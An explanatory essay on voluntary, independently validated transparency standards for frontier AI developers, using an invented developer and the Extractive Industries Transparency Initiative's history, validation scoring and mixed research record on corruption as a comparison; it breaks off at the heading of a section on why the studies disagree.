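# Voluntary transparency standards with independent validation for frontier AI developers, and whether they work

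## What a voluntary standard checked by outsiders is meant to do

A transparency standard is a common set of rules for what companies must disclose, in what form and how often. A voluntary standard binds only the companies that choose to adopt it. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) has long had a similar standard for oil, gas and mining revenues, although countries, rather than companies, sign up to carry it out. Similar standards have now been proposed for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. These developers would publish information about their models, computing power and safety practices, and an independent body would check it.

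An invented developer, Larkfield, releases a model and announces that it is safe. The company says the model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, because filters block such requests and only a few dozen employees can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). A customer can ask the model a dangerous question and watch it refuse, but that reveals very little about how hard Larkfield's testers tried to get round the filters and nothing about who can reach the weights. A voluntary standard can give outsiders a good way to check such claims without requiring Larkfield to do anything if they are false.

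### The terms

Larkfield makes a disclosure when it releases information that others lack. Frontier developers do much of their disclosure through system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is published with a model and describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework contains the developer's rules for which capabilities require which safeguards. Larkfield might also disclose its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

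Larkfield decides what goes into these documents unless a standard limits its choice. A standard might require every member to report how many hours testers spent attacking the filters and how many attacks succeeded, in the same units and by the same deadline. Readers could then compare Larkfield with a rival and see if either had left out a figure.

In independent validation, a body that Larkfield does not control checks whether the company's disclosures are true and complete and whether it meets the standard. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Outside evaluators would get the model and attack its filters themselves. An audit compares an organisation's claims, controls and practices with stated criteria. Larkfield's auditors would read the access logs, interview the security staff and check whether the company follows its own framework. The difference matters because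 evaluators could find the filters excellent even if former employees still had working passwords to the weights.

Definitions of "verification" and "evaluation" vary. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, such as a compute figure, and "evaluation" for assessing organisations as well as models. Their definition of a frontier AI audit includes both and requires deep, secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public, for instance through the developer's internal use.

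Larkfield is accountable when someone can demand an explanation from it and penalize it if the explanation is inadequate. A consequence is any harm or benefit that follows from a disclosure or finding, such as a fine, a lost customer or a blocked release. Larkfield can be transparent without being accountable or facing consequences. For example, it could truthfully publish that its filters fail one time in five and go on selling the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges, in discussing objections to transparency, that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor redress for people whom a system has harmed.

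### From a promise to a changed decision

The arrangement can affect safety only if five things happen in order. Larkfield commits to the standard. It discloses what the standard requires. A validator checks the disclosure. Someone with power over Larkfield learns the result and reacts. Larkfield then changes a decision, perhaps by delaying a release or rebuilding a filter.

This reasoning comes from work on American disclosure laws by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who directed a research project on transparency policy at Harvard. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) described an "action cycle" of six steps. A transparency law compels an organisation to release new information. Users take it into account and act differently. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour, works out how it affects its own interests, and responds. *Full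 Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) developed the idea at book length.

They also distinguish between whether a policy has effects and whether it achieves its aim. Suppose shoppers read a nutrition label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat. The label has had an effect, but if the aim was to reduce heart disease, it has failed. The AI equivalent would be a standard that drives Larkfield's customers to a competitor that discloses less and takes more risks.

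The action cycle needs two changes before it fits a voluntary scheme. It begins with a legal mandate, which Larkfield does not face, and it has no checking step. Fung and his co-authors assume accurate information when they trace the cycle, and they treat enforcement as part of a policy's design. They argue that disclosure policies fail in practice unless someone looks for and penalises missing or false reports. In a voluntary standard, the developer's commitment has to replace the mandate, and the validator has to replace the inspector. Whether these substitutes are strong enough is an open question that cannot be settled from the original theory.

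### Where the chain breaks

According to an old argument in economics, firms should disclose information without being forced to. A firm with good news will publish it, and buyers will assume the worst of a firm that stays silent, so even mediocre firms will start to disclose. Fung, Graham and Weil reply that real buyers often do not know what information they are missing and do not reason this carefully about what they do know, while companies gain from keeping information to themselves. For AI, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list ways a company can avoid a voluntary commitment. It can decline to take part, or it can claim to take part and then do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or act in ways that nobody can verify. Loose wording makes all of this easier because it leaves unclear what would count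 as keeping the promise.

A company can also disclose accurate figures that mislead. American factories report their toxic releases in pounds, with no adjustment for how poisonous each chemical is. Journalists read the totals as rankings of danger, which gave companies a reason to cut pounds rather than risk. Some reported lower totals only because they had changed how they estimated their releases. Larkfield could do something similar by choosing an easy set of harmful requests and reporting the share that its model refuses.

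Checking would catch some of this, but only if it happens and the checker has enough freedom. *Full Disclosure* describes a law on the finances of American trade unions under which the Department of Labor long reviewed only a small percentage of the reports. Many reports were late or incomplete. In AI, the problem is more with the terms of access. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders usually see non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing and scope and what is made public afterwards.

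Once information is published, somebody has to react to it. Fung, Graham and Weil found that people use new information when it helps them get something they want, reaches them at the time and place of the decision, and makes sense to them. Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades meet all three conditions, because an A, B or C hangs in the window where diners decide whether to go in. The safety sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals meet them poorly. In one study, workers understood only about 60 percent of the sheets' contents, and many workers who did understand could neither change jobs easily nor persuade managers to use other chemicals.

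Larkfield's system card looks much more like the chemical sheet than the restaurant grade, but it could still be useful. Few home buyers consulted the data on mortgage lending that American banks have to publish, but community groups and regulators did, and they used it to press banks over racial discrimination. The reader who matters to Larkfield is probably a large corporate customer, an insurer, an investor or a government agency. That reader's ability to act on a bad result matters as much as their ability to understand it. A later review by Fung and Kosack of experiments in developing countries suggests the same. *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*, Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the review, counts 11 of 16 transparency initiatives as successes and reports that success was more likely where people had alternatives to choose from or officials were willing to act. Those experiments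 are too different from AI for the success rate to carry over, but the two conditions plausibly do.

The last link often fails because the information comes too late. An American law makes large employers give sixty days' notice before they close a plant, and Fung, Graham and Weil judged it ineffective, partly because the company makes its decision well before it gives notice. A system card published on launch day has the same weakness, because Larkfield has already decided to release the model. In the more hopeful mortgage case, banks paid little attention to their lending patterns from day to day but became highly sensitive to them when they wanted to merge, because they then had to satisfy a law on lending to local communities. This suggests that a finding about Larkfield would matter most when Larkfield needs something from the people who receive the finding, such as a government contract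 or insurance cover.

However, companies sometimes change their behavior before they disclose anything. Before American factories filed their first reports on toxic releases, executives at some large companies promised cuts of as much as 90 percent, apparently because they expected bad publicity. Larkfield might likewise fix its filters because it knows that a validator is coming. This makes success hard to measure, because the validator would find nothing wrong, nobody would react, and an observer who looked only for scandals and penalties would conclude that the scheme did nothing.

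Fung, Graham and Weil rated eight American disclosure policies by how well each met its own aims. They judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. These ratings don't show how likely a voluntary AI standard is to work. The eight policies were chosen because other researchers had already studied them closely, and all of them had the force of law, which a voluntary standard lacks.

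### Free to join, free to leave, free to ignore

The word "voluntary" runs together three different freedoms, and Larkfield may have one without the others.

No law requires a developer to join a voluntary standard, although customers could make refusal costly by buying only from members. This creates a selection problem, because the developers with the most to hide have the best reason to stay out. Brundage and colleagues add that when only some companies accept audits, the careful ones bear the cost and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

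Larkfield may be free to leave the standard. If it can resign the week before a damaging report comes out, the standard constrains it only for as long as it expects to pass. A fixed term or a notice period would prevent such a late resignation, and Larkfield could voluntarily accept either one when it joins.

A company may also be free to ignore a finding. For example, the validator might report that Larkfield's filters do not work, and Larkfield might do nothing about it. A scheme can remove this freedom while still letting companies choose whether to join. A contract could have the validator publish its conclusions whatever they are, or a rule could suspend members who fail to correct a fault. So whether a standard is voluntary is a poor guide to how tightly it binds a company that has joined.

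### Who gets to see the information

Larkfield can disclose information to the public, or confidentially to its validator or a government. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how testers defeated the filters would help the next attacker, and a detailed description of how the model weights are secured could help someone steal them. Brundage and colleagues argue for this reason that public transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. They propose giving the complete audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. The public would rely on the auditor's conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it.

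Confidentiality limits how many people can react. If only Larkfield's board and one agency know that the filters fail, any response depends on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours public disclosure because it lets governments, journalists, civil society groups and academics work from the same information, which makes accountability more likely. Secrecy also hides inaction. Wang and colleagues scored companies on their public documents alone, and they acknowledge that a company might have kept a promise without publishing proof. To an outsider, that company looks the same as one that did nothing. They also think companies could probably publish somewhat more than they do without harming their finances, reputation or security, so citing confidentiality does not settle how much Larkfield should withhold.

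### What people expect of such standards

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that they can adapt faster than laws and give companies more flexibility. Wang and colleagues argue that companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and aim for more than minimizing legal risk. Companies can also follow one approach across countries with very different laws. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and few legislatures amend statutes that quickly. In the United States, a law requiring companies to disclose information may also raise a constitutional objection to compelled speech.

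Others accept voluntary standards only as a stage on the way to law. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments on AI said they intended to keep them until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Brundage and colleagues suggest that early norms about access and disclosure work as a kind of "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later demand. They present auditing as a complement to regulation and say that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. The case for eventually having law is one that Fung and colleagues made in 2004: only a government can compel the unwilling and require comparable figures from everyone.

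Critics think this arrangement may do harm. Wang and colleagues observe that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. Some scholars call the pursuit of transparency without more substantive improvement "transparency washing". Critics also worry that legislators will feel less need to write a law if they mistake a voluntary commitment for control over the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* answers the charge of washing by recommending public disclosure under clear standards, with a concrete plan for how people will analyse the information and base decisions on it. This concedes much of the critics' point, because it makes the value of disclosure depend on plans for using it. The claim about delay is hard to test, because nobody can observe how soon a law would have come without the voluntary scheme. The claim that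 companies change nothing is easier to test, by looking for decisions that a developer made differently because of something it had to disclose or something an outsider found.

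## How the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative works

In the late 1990s, oil and mining companies paid governments large sums in taxes, royalties and bonuses. Citizens of many resource-rich countries could not see what the companies paid or what the government received, so they could not tell if money went missing in between. In December 1999 the campaign group Global Witness published a report on the mismanagement of Angola's oil money and called on the oil companies there to adopt full transparency.

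In February 2001 John Browne, the chief executive of BP, promised to publish what BP paid to Angola. The head of Sonangol, Angola's state oil company, sent him a cold letter expressing surprise and disbelief at learning this from the press. Browne later concluded that putting pressure on one company or one country alone was unworkable. A company that published by itself risked angering its host government, a risk its silent rivals avoided. This account comes from *Beyond governments* by Moberg and Rich, two EITI managers who know the story well but have a stake in it.

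The British government then took up the idea. Tony Blair meant to announce it at a summit in Johannesburg in September 2002 but never gave the speech, because of his bad relations with Robert Mugabe. At a conference in London in June 2003, governments, companies and campaigners agreed on twelve principles. Some participants expected a voluntary code for companies, but by 2005 EITI had become a standard that countries implement. This dealt with Browne's problem, because once a country signs up, EITI's rules apply to every company that makes significant payments there.

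EITI was slow to adopt detailed rules, and an advisory group of governments, companies and civil society organisations introduced a guide for assessing countries only in 2006. Rich, writing later as deputy head of EITI's secretariat, defended the delay, arguing that rules written before anyone had tried the scheme would have been wrong. He also thought that covering only revenue had made EITI less threatening to governments and companies. But the slow start also caused problems. Moberg and Rich admit that by the end of 2008 there were fewer than a dozen reports, most of them poor, and that national groups were meeting without any data to discuss. By September 2012, 36 countries were taking part and had produced 95 reports covering more than $700 billion. EITI's *Countries* page now lists more than 50 members.

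### From a government's promise to a published figure

A government first publicly declares that it will implement the standard and names a senior official to lead the work. It then sets up a national multi-stakeholder group, with members from government, companies and civil society. The current rules, the 2023 EITI Standard (EITI, 2023), do not require equal numbers from each side, but each side must be free to choose its own representatives, and the civil society groups must be independent of the government and the companies. The group agrees on a work plan with a budget, and the government applies to EITI's international Board. After admission, the country has 18 months to publish its first data, and its first Validation, EITI's assessment of whether a country meets the standard, begins within two and a half years.

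Some governments later write their national schemes into law. Nigeria, for example, joined in 2003 and did so in 2007, according to Addeh (2026) in *FG Recommits to EITI, Vows Tighter Oil Revenues Oversight*.

The national group has a lot of influence over what the public learns because it decides which payments are "material", meaning that leaving them out could significantly affect how complete the disclosures are. Companies that make material payments and the government bodies that receive them must both report the figures, broken down by project, company, government body and type of payment. The figures can be quite old when they are published, since a country has until the end of 2025 to publish its data for 2023.

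The national group then needs some assurance that the figures are right. Traditionally this has come from reconciliation, in which an outside firm, the Independent Administrator, collects figures for the same payments separately from companies and the government and compares them. According to EITI's template for this work, the firm typically contracts with the government, on terms the national group must approve. A 2012 American fact sheet on EITI describes the job as finding all the discrepancies, explaining them where possible and recommending remedies where necessary.

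### A worked reconciliation

In a hypothetical case, a mining company reports paying the government $120 million in a year, and the government reports receiving $112 million.

| Illustrative reconciliation | $ million |
|---|---|
| Company reports paying | 120 |
| Government reports receiving | 112 |
| Gap | 8 |
| Explained by timing | 5 |
| Unexplained (2.5% of the payment) | 3 |

The administrator asks both sides for their records. The company's bank statements show that it paid $5 million in royalties on 30 December, and the treasury's show that the money arrived on 3 January, which puts it in the next year's accounts. Next year's administrator can test this explanation, because the $5 million should then appear in the government's figures but not in the company's. Nobody can explain the other $3 million, so the administrator reports it as an unresolved discrepancy.

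That $3 million could be a clerical error, a fee paid to an agency that nobody had asked to report, or theft. Reconciliation cannot distinguish between these, but it shows a journalist or a legislator which company and which government office to question. The breakdown by type of payment matters because errors can cancel out in the total, as they would if the company had overstated its royalties by $4 million and understated its income tax by the same amount.

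Comparing national totals is much less informative. Africanews' *Burkina Faso withdraws from global extractive transparency initiative* (2026) cites Burkina Faso's 2024 EITI report, in which the extractive sector generated more than 635 billion CFA francs in revenue and the state collected 612 billion. The difference may have lawfully gone to recipients other than the state, and only a line-by-line comparison could show whether any of it was missing.

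I think the main strength of the method is that the two sides have different reasons to lie.

A company wants to appear to pay a lot of tax, while an official who has stolen money wants the government's recorded receipts to look small. To hide the theft, they would have to agree on the same false number.

An independent reviewer examined a sample of these reports for EITI (2019) and found the administrators' procedures "broadly adequate" for producing comprehensive and reliable data, with caveats. However, countries no longer always have to compare two sets of figures. The 2023 Standard calls for payments "and/or" revenues. The national group can agree that only one side will disclose, as long as the group follows a data-quality procedure that the Board has endorsed, and the public then depends on the audit of that side's books.

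### What matching figures can hide

Suppose the mining company's contract sets a royalty of 3 percent, while a neighbouring country gets 6 percent for the same ore. If the company pays what it owes and the government records the full amount, reconciliation will show no discrepancy, even though the country is getting half of what it might have had.

The figures would also match if the company sold its ore too cheaply to its own foreign subsidiary to reduce its tax. A bribe paid into a minister's private account would not show up either, because neither side would report it. Moberg and Rich acknowledge that the reports of their time showed citizens what companies had paid, and that critics wanted to know how much the companies should have paid and how the government had spent the money.

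EITI has since widened its rules to cover some of this. Governments must publish the full text of contracts and licences granted or amended since the start of 2021. Companies must disclose who ultimately owns them. Governments must also explain how they monitor project costs, because inflated costs can reduce what the state receives. Kaieteur News (2023), a Guyanese newspaper, pointed out that citizens could use the new rules to demand information about cost monitoring on five oil projects worth more than $40 billion.

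These additions let an expert spot a bad contract, but there is usually no second figure to check them against. The Standard only encourages national groups to agree on a way to check the reliability of non-revenue information.

### How EITI validates a country

Validation assesses how well a country is carrying out the whole standard, of which reconciliation is only a part. The national group gathers the evidence, and EITI's International Secretariat in Oslo invites public comments on how freely companies and civil society can take part. A Validation team from the Secretariat drafts an assessment, and the national group has four weeks to respond. A committee of the Board then makes a recommendation, and the Board decides by consensus. The Board has a chair and 20 representatives of countries, companies and civil society. It keeps the documents confidential until it has decided and then publishes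 them.

Nigeria went through validation in 2026. Its national body had asked for a 12-month delay because budget problems had held up the hiring of an Independent Administrator. *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (Addeh, 2026) reports that the Board refused and insisted on a start date of 1 July. Three assessors visited from 10 to 14 August and met the head of the state oil company, legislators and anti-corruption agencies. *EITI Assessors Leave Nigeria, Laud Improved Extractive Sector Transparency* (Addeh, 2026) reports that they praised Nigeria's disclosures at the end of the visit, before submitting their draft report. That account comes from a statement by the national body they were assessing, so it may be flattering.

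EITI's *Standard terms of reference for validators* (2015) set out the work of external validators, but today the Secretariat's own staff do the assessment and may draw on outside experts. Another team in the Secretariat helps the country prepare. No single country controls the Secretariat or the Board, so the assessment is independent of the country under review, although EITI's members are to some extent judging each other.

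### The scoring

EITI (2025) revised the scoring in May 2025. Each requirement now earns 100, 90, 70, 50, 25 or 0 points, and a country can get 10 more for improving on an earlier score of 70, 50 or 25. The assessors average these points within three components:

- **Stakeholder engagement** covers whether government, companies and civil society take a full part.
- **Transparency** covers whether the disclosures are timely, comprehensive and reliable.
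- **Outcomes and impact** covers whether the work addresses national priorities, contributes to public debate and leads to action on recommendations.

The overall score is the average of the three component scores, plus up to three points for effectiveness and sustainability. In EITI's example, scores of 72, 82 and 92 average 82, and the extra points bring the total to 85.

| Overall score | Label | What follows |
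|---|---|---|
| 91 or more | Leading | Next Validation in 4–5 years |
| 80–90 | Very good | Next Validation in 4–5 years |
| 65–79 | Good | Next Validation in 3–4 years |
| 50–64 | Limited | Next Validation in 2–4 years |
| 25–49 | Poor | Suspension; next Validation in 2–3 years |
| 0–24 | Very poor | Suspension; next Validation in 2–3 years |

Averaging by component gives some requirements much more weight than others, because stakeholder engagement has four requirements and transparency has 27. If all of them apply, a country that falls from 90 to 0 on data quality loses only about 1.1 points overall, so a good overall score is weak evidence that the revenue figures are right. The same fall on civil society engagement lowers the overall score by 7.5 points. It also triggers a safeguard clause that requires the Board to suspend any country that scores "poor" or "very poor" on the engagement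 of government, companies or civil society, whatever its total.

The 2025 revision also makes scores harder to compare over time. A mostly met requirement earned 60 points under the October 2023 version (EITI, 2023) and now earns 70. The labels have changed too. Nigeria scored 72 points in its 2023 assessment (Addeh, 2025, in *FG*), which EITI called "moderate" at the time and would now call "good".

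EITI says the new scale gives a more nuanced picture. Previously, even the best performers faced a new Validation after three years. The gaps between Validations are now longer, as countries had asked, and EITI says this will reduce their administrative burden. To compensate, EITI has added a mid-term check on requirements with poor scores, and the Board now sets deadlines for countries whose stakeholder engagement is "limited". Albania, Argentina, Senegal and the United Kingdom were the first countries due for assessment under the revised model, from July 2025.

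### Suspension, delisting and departure

The Board can suspend a country for publishing late, restricting civil society, scoring low or failing to make progress. It can also suspend a country where conflict prevents the scheme from working. If the country does not fix the problem, the Board can delist it, which ends its membership. A delisted country may apply again.

The Board suspended Mexico on 13 February 2020 for failing to publish its reports for 2017 and 2018. EITI's *The Board agreed to lift Mexico's suspension* (2020) records that Mexico published both in May, which met the condition for readmission. Mexico was suspended again after a Validation score of 49.5 points in June 2022. EITI's *Mexico has achieved a low overall score* (2022) gives two grounds, the low score and serious breaches of the rules on civil society participation. Mexico was still suspended in March 2026, which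 suggests that a government's treatment of its critics is much harder to put right than a missing report.

Azerbaijan was one of the first countries to try EITI. In October 2016 the Board asked it to change three laws that restricted freedom of association. According to Publish What You Pay, a coalition of campaign groups, the government made only minor amendments, and the Board suspended the country in early 2017. Azerbaijan is no longer a member. The Board suspended Myanmar in February 2021 because of political instability and conflict. EITI delisted Myanmar effective 29 February 2024, after conditions for civil society deteriorated further (EITI, 2024).

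The Board does not always follow its own timetable. Under its rules, it will delist a country whose suspension for late data lasts more than a year. It suspended Ethiopia for missing a deadline in July 2022, and EITI's *The Board agreed to remove Ethiopia from the Validation schedule* (2025) shows that three years later the national group had stopped meeting and the national secretariat no longer existed. Yet EITI still listed Ethiopia as suspended in March 2026. Civil society representatives have also complained about leniency, arguing in Publish What You Pay's *Statement by the Civil Society Constituency of the EITI Board* that the Board's findings on the Philippines in February 2022 obliged it to suspend the country.

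Six countries were under suspension in March 2026. EITI gave reasons for five: three for inadequate stakeholder engagement, one for a missed deadline and one for lack of progress. None of the stated reasons was a gap between company payments and government receipts, and the rules set no automatic penalty for such a gap. Any action on the unexplained $3 million in the example would have to come from a prosecutor, a legislature or voters.

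A suspension can hurt a country's reputation and perhaps its finances. In its guide for assessors, EITI (2025) tells the Board to consider how much good standing could help a country attract financial support. But a government that does not value its standing can leave. In December 2026 Burkina Faso, a member since 2009, announced its withdrawal and said that a new national body would monitor the sector instead.

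### What changes when the member is an AI developer

EITI's members are governments, which can compel companies to report. An AI standard of the kind described earlier would have developers as members, and none of them could compel the others to report. Larkfield, the invented developer, would be in a position closer to BP's in 2001. If it alone published its test results, it would face embarrassment that its rivals avoided by not publishing theirs. Developers could reduce this problem by all joining at once, but they could not force a reluctant competitor to join.

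The second difference is that both the payer and the recipient have a record of a payment. When Larkfield reports that its testers spent 400 hours attacking its filters, usually no other party has its own record of those hours. Training compute may be a partial exception, since a cloud provider could hold records of it. Existing AI transparency reports mostly lack a second source. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores developers on how much they disclose, compiled reports from the developers' own disclosures and released them subject to the developers' validation.

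An outside evaluator could produce a second figure by testing Larkfield's model independently, but the two figures would have no agreed unit, whereas payments and receipts are both measured in dollars. If Larkfield reports that 2 percent of attacks get past its filters and an evaluator finds 20 percent, both may be telling the truth, because the evaluator may have used better attacks. Nor would the gap show which figure was closer to the real risk. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposes that developers publish structured reports at regular intervals, drawing on a list of 100 indicators. Even with a common format, someone would have to repeat the tests to check the answers.

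EITI's rules on contracts and ownership are probably a better model for AI than its rules on revenue, because they cover information that, like information about AI, often has one holder and cannot be added up. An assessor can check whether a government has published a contract without being able to judge whether it was a good deal. Likewise, an AI validator could fairly easily check whether Larkfield had published its safety framework, but would need access to its records and staff to find out whether the company had followed it.

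## What the extractive industries initiative has changed

EITI has run for more than twenty years, long enough for researchers to look for results. The easiest to find is more published information. It is harder to establish that governance has improved, meaning that officials manage oil and mining more competently or honestly, and harder still to establish that corruption or poverty has fallen, which is what the scheme's supporters ultimately wanted.

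By early 2017, researchers had published 50 studies of whether EITI had met one or more of its goals. Lujala, Rustad and Le Billon reviewed them in *Has the EITI been successful?*, a brief for U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre. They found that EITI did best on the goals closest to its own organisation. It had become a recognised name and helped make transparency an international norm, and governments, companies and civil society now sat on the same national committees. Its record on producing reports and involving the public was mixed, and its effect on development was still an open question. The reviewers didn't grade the studies by quality and advise caution about the totals.

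There is little rigorous research to compare with this review. 3ie, an organisation that funds and catalogues evaluations of development programmes, has mapped the research on transparency in oil, gas and mining. Its map contains 18 impact evaluations, which are designed to isolate what a programme caused, and two systematic reviews, both of which 3ie rated as low confidence.

### More information

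EITI has clearly increased the amount of published information. According to its *2025 Progress Report*, members' reports now cover $3.3 trillion in revenue over 780 fiscal years of national accounts, more than four times the 2012 total. These totals depend heavily on oil prices and on which countries join, and they don't show whether reporting the money saved any of it. A better sign is that about 37 percent of the data EITI requires now comes directly from government and company systems, so citizens can often see it without waiting for a special report.

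The *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022), which two outside firms, Voconiq and Square Circle, wrote for EITI's Board, concludes that in many countries this information would not have come out without EITI. The evaluators used ten country case studies, interviews and surveys, so much of their evidence is the opinion of people who work with the scheme. Still, some disclosures are hard to explain without EITI. For example, Angola joined in 2022, and its EITI reports have since given details of at least $14 billion in oil-backed debt to China.

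It is less clear that people use the information. Voconiq and Square Circle surveyed citizens in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria, who rated financial transparency and company ownership fairly low among their concerns, below safety, local jobs and the damage mines do. In some places, local officials and civil society groups did not know what EITI was. U4's reviewers also found little systematic evidence that EITI had promoted public debate. They suggest that discussions are mostly technical, and that people who already know about mismanagement may face repression if they complain.

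### Better governance

The national committees are themselves a change in how countries govern their resources. They gave many civil society groups their first chance to question ministers and mining companies directly. But U4's reviewers found that these groups have limited power over the other members, and that in many countries the committee members who speak for civil society represent it poorly. Voconiq and Square Circle heard from participants that EITI had influenced policy, but did not hear of wider improvements in every country they studied. They found less evidence that companies had changed how they operate. Some people they spoke to worried that many companies treat EITI as an obligation that is of no use to them.

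Cameroon's EITI report for 2023 shows how a published figure can lead to a decision. It compared the country's gold export statistics with its customers' import statistics. Cameroon had recorded exports of 22 kilograms, while the United Arab Emirates alone had recorded imports of more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon, nearly 700 times as much. The finding caused a public debate, and the Ministry of Mines introduced new rules tightening oversight of small and semi-mechanised gold mines. The comparison was a form of reconciliation, with the advantage that the second figure came from a foreign government that Cameroonian smugglers and officials probably could not influence. EITI does not report whether the new rules have reduced smuggling.

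The same method produced a similar finding in Madagascar, where EITI reporting estimated that smugglers may have taken about 10 tonnes of gold out of the country between 2016 and 2023. EITI describes the likely loss of public revenue but mentions no investigation, new rule or recovered money. EITI may have omitted a response, but it was looking for examples of its influence and had every reason to include one. The available evidence therefore suggests that the disclosure led to no action.

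In Liberia, EITI reporting identified suspicious transactions involving the petroleum regulator, the revenue authority and the mining company ArcelorMittal Liberia. The national EITI group referred them to the country's anti-corruption commission. The referral led to plans for a 2026 audit of all mining payments from 2018 to 2025, but the outcome is still unknown.

EITI's executive director presents Cameroon and Liberia as part of "growing evidence that transparency is delivering tangible results". But EITI chooses which cases to tell, and it has rarely chosen failures. U4's reviewers looked through a third of EITI's earlier annual reports and found only successes apart from two mixed results, so they left the annual reports out of their count. In 2022, Voconiq and Square Circle found few examples of EITI reporting explicitly revealing corruption, although many participants thought EITI had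 helped make corruption less acceptable. The recent cases may mean that EITI has become better at finding corruption, but the accounts of them come from EITI itself.

EITI also reports that more than 80 percent of stakeholders said its programme on company ownership had improved laws, awareness and the capacity to use the data, but these people took part in the programme or had an interest in it, and the question combined three different achievements. EITI says nine countries "proposed or adopted" legal reforms, which leaves open how many adopted them. Ghana's figures are more solid. The number of companies there that had declared their real owners rose from 24,000 in 2021 to nearly 176,000 in September 2025. This is a large increase in disclosure, but it doesn't show whether an official ever refused a mining licence because of what a company declared.

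### Less corruption

The return of missing money would be the most direct evidence that EITI reduces corruption, and Nigeria is the best-known example. EITI reporting uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing tax and royalty payments there, according to research cited in *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* (Fenton Villar, 2021). EITI's secretariat has said that Nigeria recovered almost half a billion dollars of missing oil revenue, a claim repeated in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis et al., 2017). If both figures concern the same payments, which is uncertain, Nigeria got back about 5 percent of what was missing, though that is still a lot of money for a reporting scheme to recover.

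One country's recovery says little about the other members, so both papers compare many countries statistically. Papyrakis and colleagues looked at the years 2002 to 2011 and measured corruption with Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which combines expert assessments and opinion surveys. The index then ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores for cleaner countries. In the simplest version of their model, the effect of minerals and EITI on a country's score the following year was

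−0.147 × M + 0.160 × M × E

where M is the country's mineral income relative to its GDP, and E is 1 if the government has committed to EITI and 0 if it hasn't. Without EITI, countries that depended more on minerals tended to become more corrupt. With EITI the two terms almost cancel, which leaves a slight improvement of 0.013 × M.

These numbers are puzzlingly large. The paper describes 0.147 as the annual effect of a 1 percent difference in the mineral share of GDP, which would mean that a country with a mineral share of 20 percent loses almost three points a year on a ten-point scale and reaches the bottom within a few years. The ratio between the two terms is probably more reliable than their size. When the researchers took income and economic growth into account, EITI offset about three quarters of the harm. When they measured mineral wealth per person rather than as a share of GDP, most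 of the EITI effects were no longer statistically significant.

Papyrakis and colleagues also made the strong assumption that lasting differences between countries, such as political culture, were unrelated to joining EITI. Other researchers avoided this assumption by comparing each country only with its own past, and found no significant effect on corruption, according to *The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and corruption in Latin America* (López-Cazar, Papyrakis and Pellegrini, 2020). Papyrakis and colleagues chose their method because corruption and mineral dependence change slowly, so such comparisons have little variation to measure and can miss a real effect.

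Fenton Villar tried to compare members and non-members more fairly. He studied 78 developing countries from 2002 to 2016, starting just before governments began to join. Of these, 33 had committed to EITI, and EITI had judged 21 of the 33 fully compliant with its standard. He measured corruption with the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which draws on 110 questions from 17 surveys and uses the same scale every year.

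He first compared the average change among members with the average change among non-members. He then repeated the comparison using entropy balancing, which weights non-members so that, as a group, they resemble the members in 2002. The characteristics he balanced included income, aid, foreign investment, conflict, press freedom and initial corruption. The table shows how much perceived corruption changed among members relative to non-members, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out countries' scores were in 2002). Negative numbers mean less corruption.

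| Group of EITI countries | Plain comparison | Weighted comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 committed countries | −0.025 (not significant) | −0.347 (significant) |
| The 21 compliant countries | −0.128 (not significant) | −0.391 (significant) |

An effect of 0.347 standard deviations would put about 64 percent of members below the average non-member in perceived corruption, compared with 50 percent if EITI made no difference. Fenton Villar prefers this estimate, which uses weighted groups, because the plain comparison failed a test on the years 1997 to 2002, before EITI existed. In those years, perceived corruption was already rising slightly faster in future members than in other countries, but the weighted groups did not differ significantly.

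The weighted comparison is probably better, but it's worrying that its estimate is fourteen times the unweighted one. The earlier difference in trends was only 0.038 standard deviations over five years. If it had continued at that pace until 2016, it would explain about a third of the gap between the two estimates for committed countries. The rest seems to depend on which of the 45 non-members get the most weight.

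López-Cazar and colleagues studied Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago separately. They compared each country with a "synthetic" version of itself, a weighted mix of other countries whose corruption scores had closely followed its own before it joined EITI. If the real and synthetic scores later diverged, EITI might be the reason. In the vast majority of cases, there was no significant effect, or perceived corruption rose marginally. Trinidad and Tobago was a partial exception, with less perceived corruption among public officials once it became a candidate for membership. The same method had earlier shown a significant fall in perceived corruption in Zambia.

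Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016), in *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse*, also found little improvement. They followed the first 16 compliant countries from 1996 to 2014 on World Bank measures of governance and development. On most measures, these countries did no better while compliant than before, and no better than other countries. The researchers suggest EITI may have been held back by its limited mandate, its voluntary nature, resistance from the people involved and its dependence on a strong civil society.

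### Why the studies disagree

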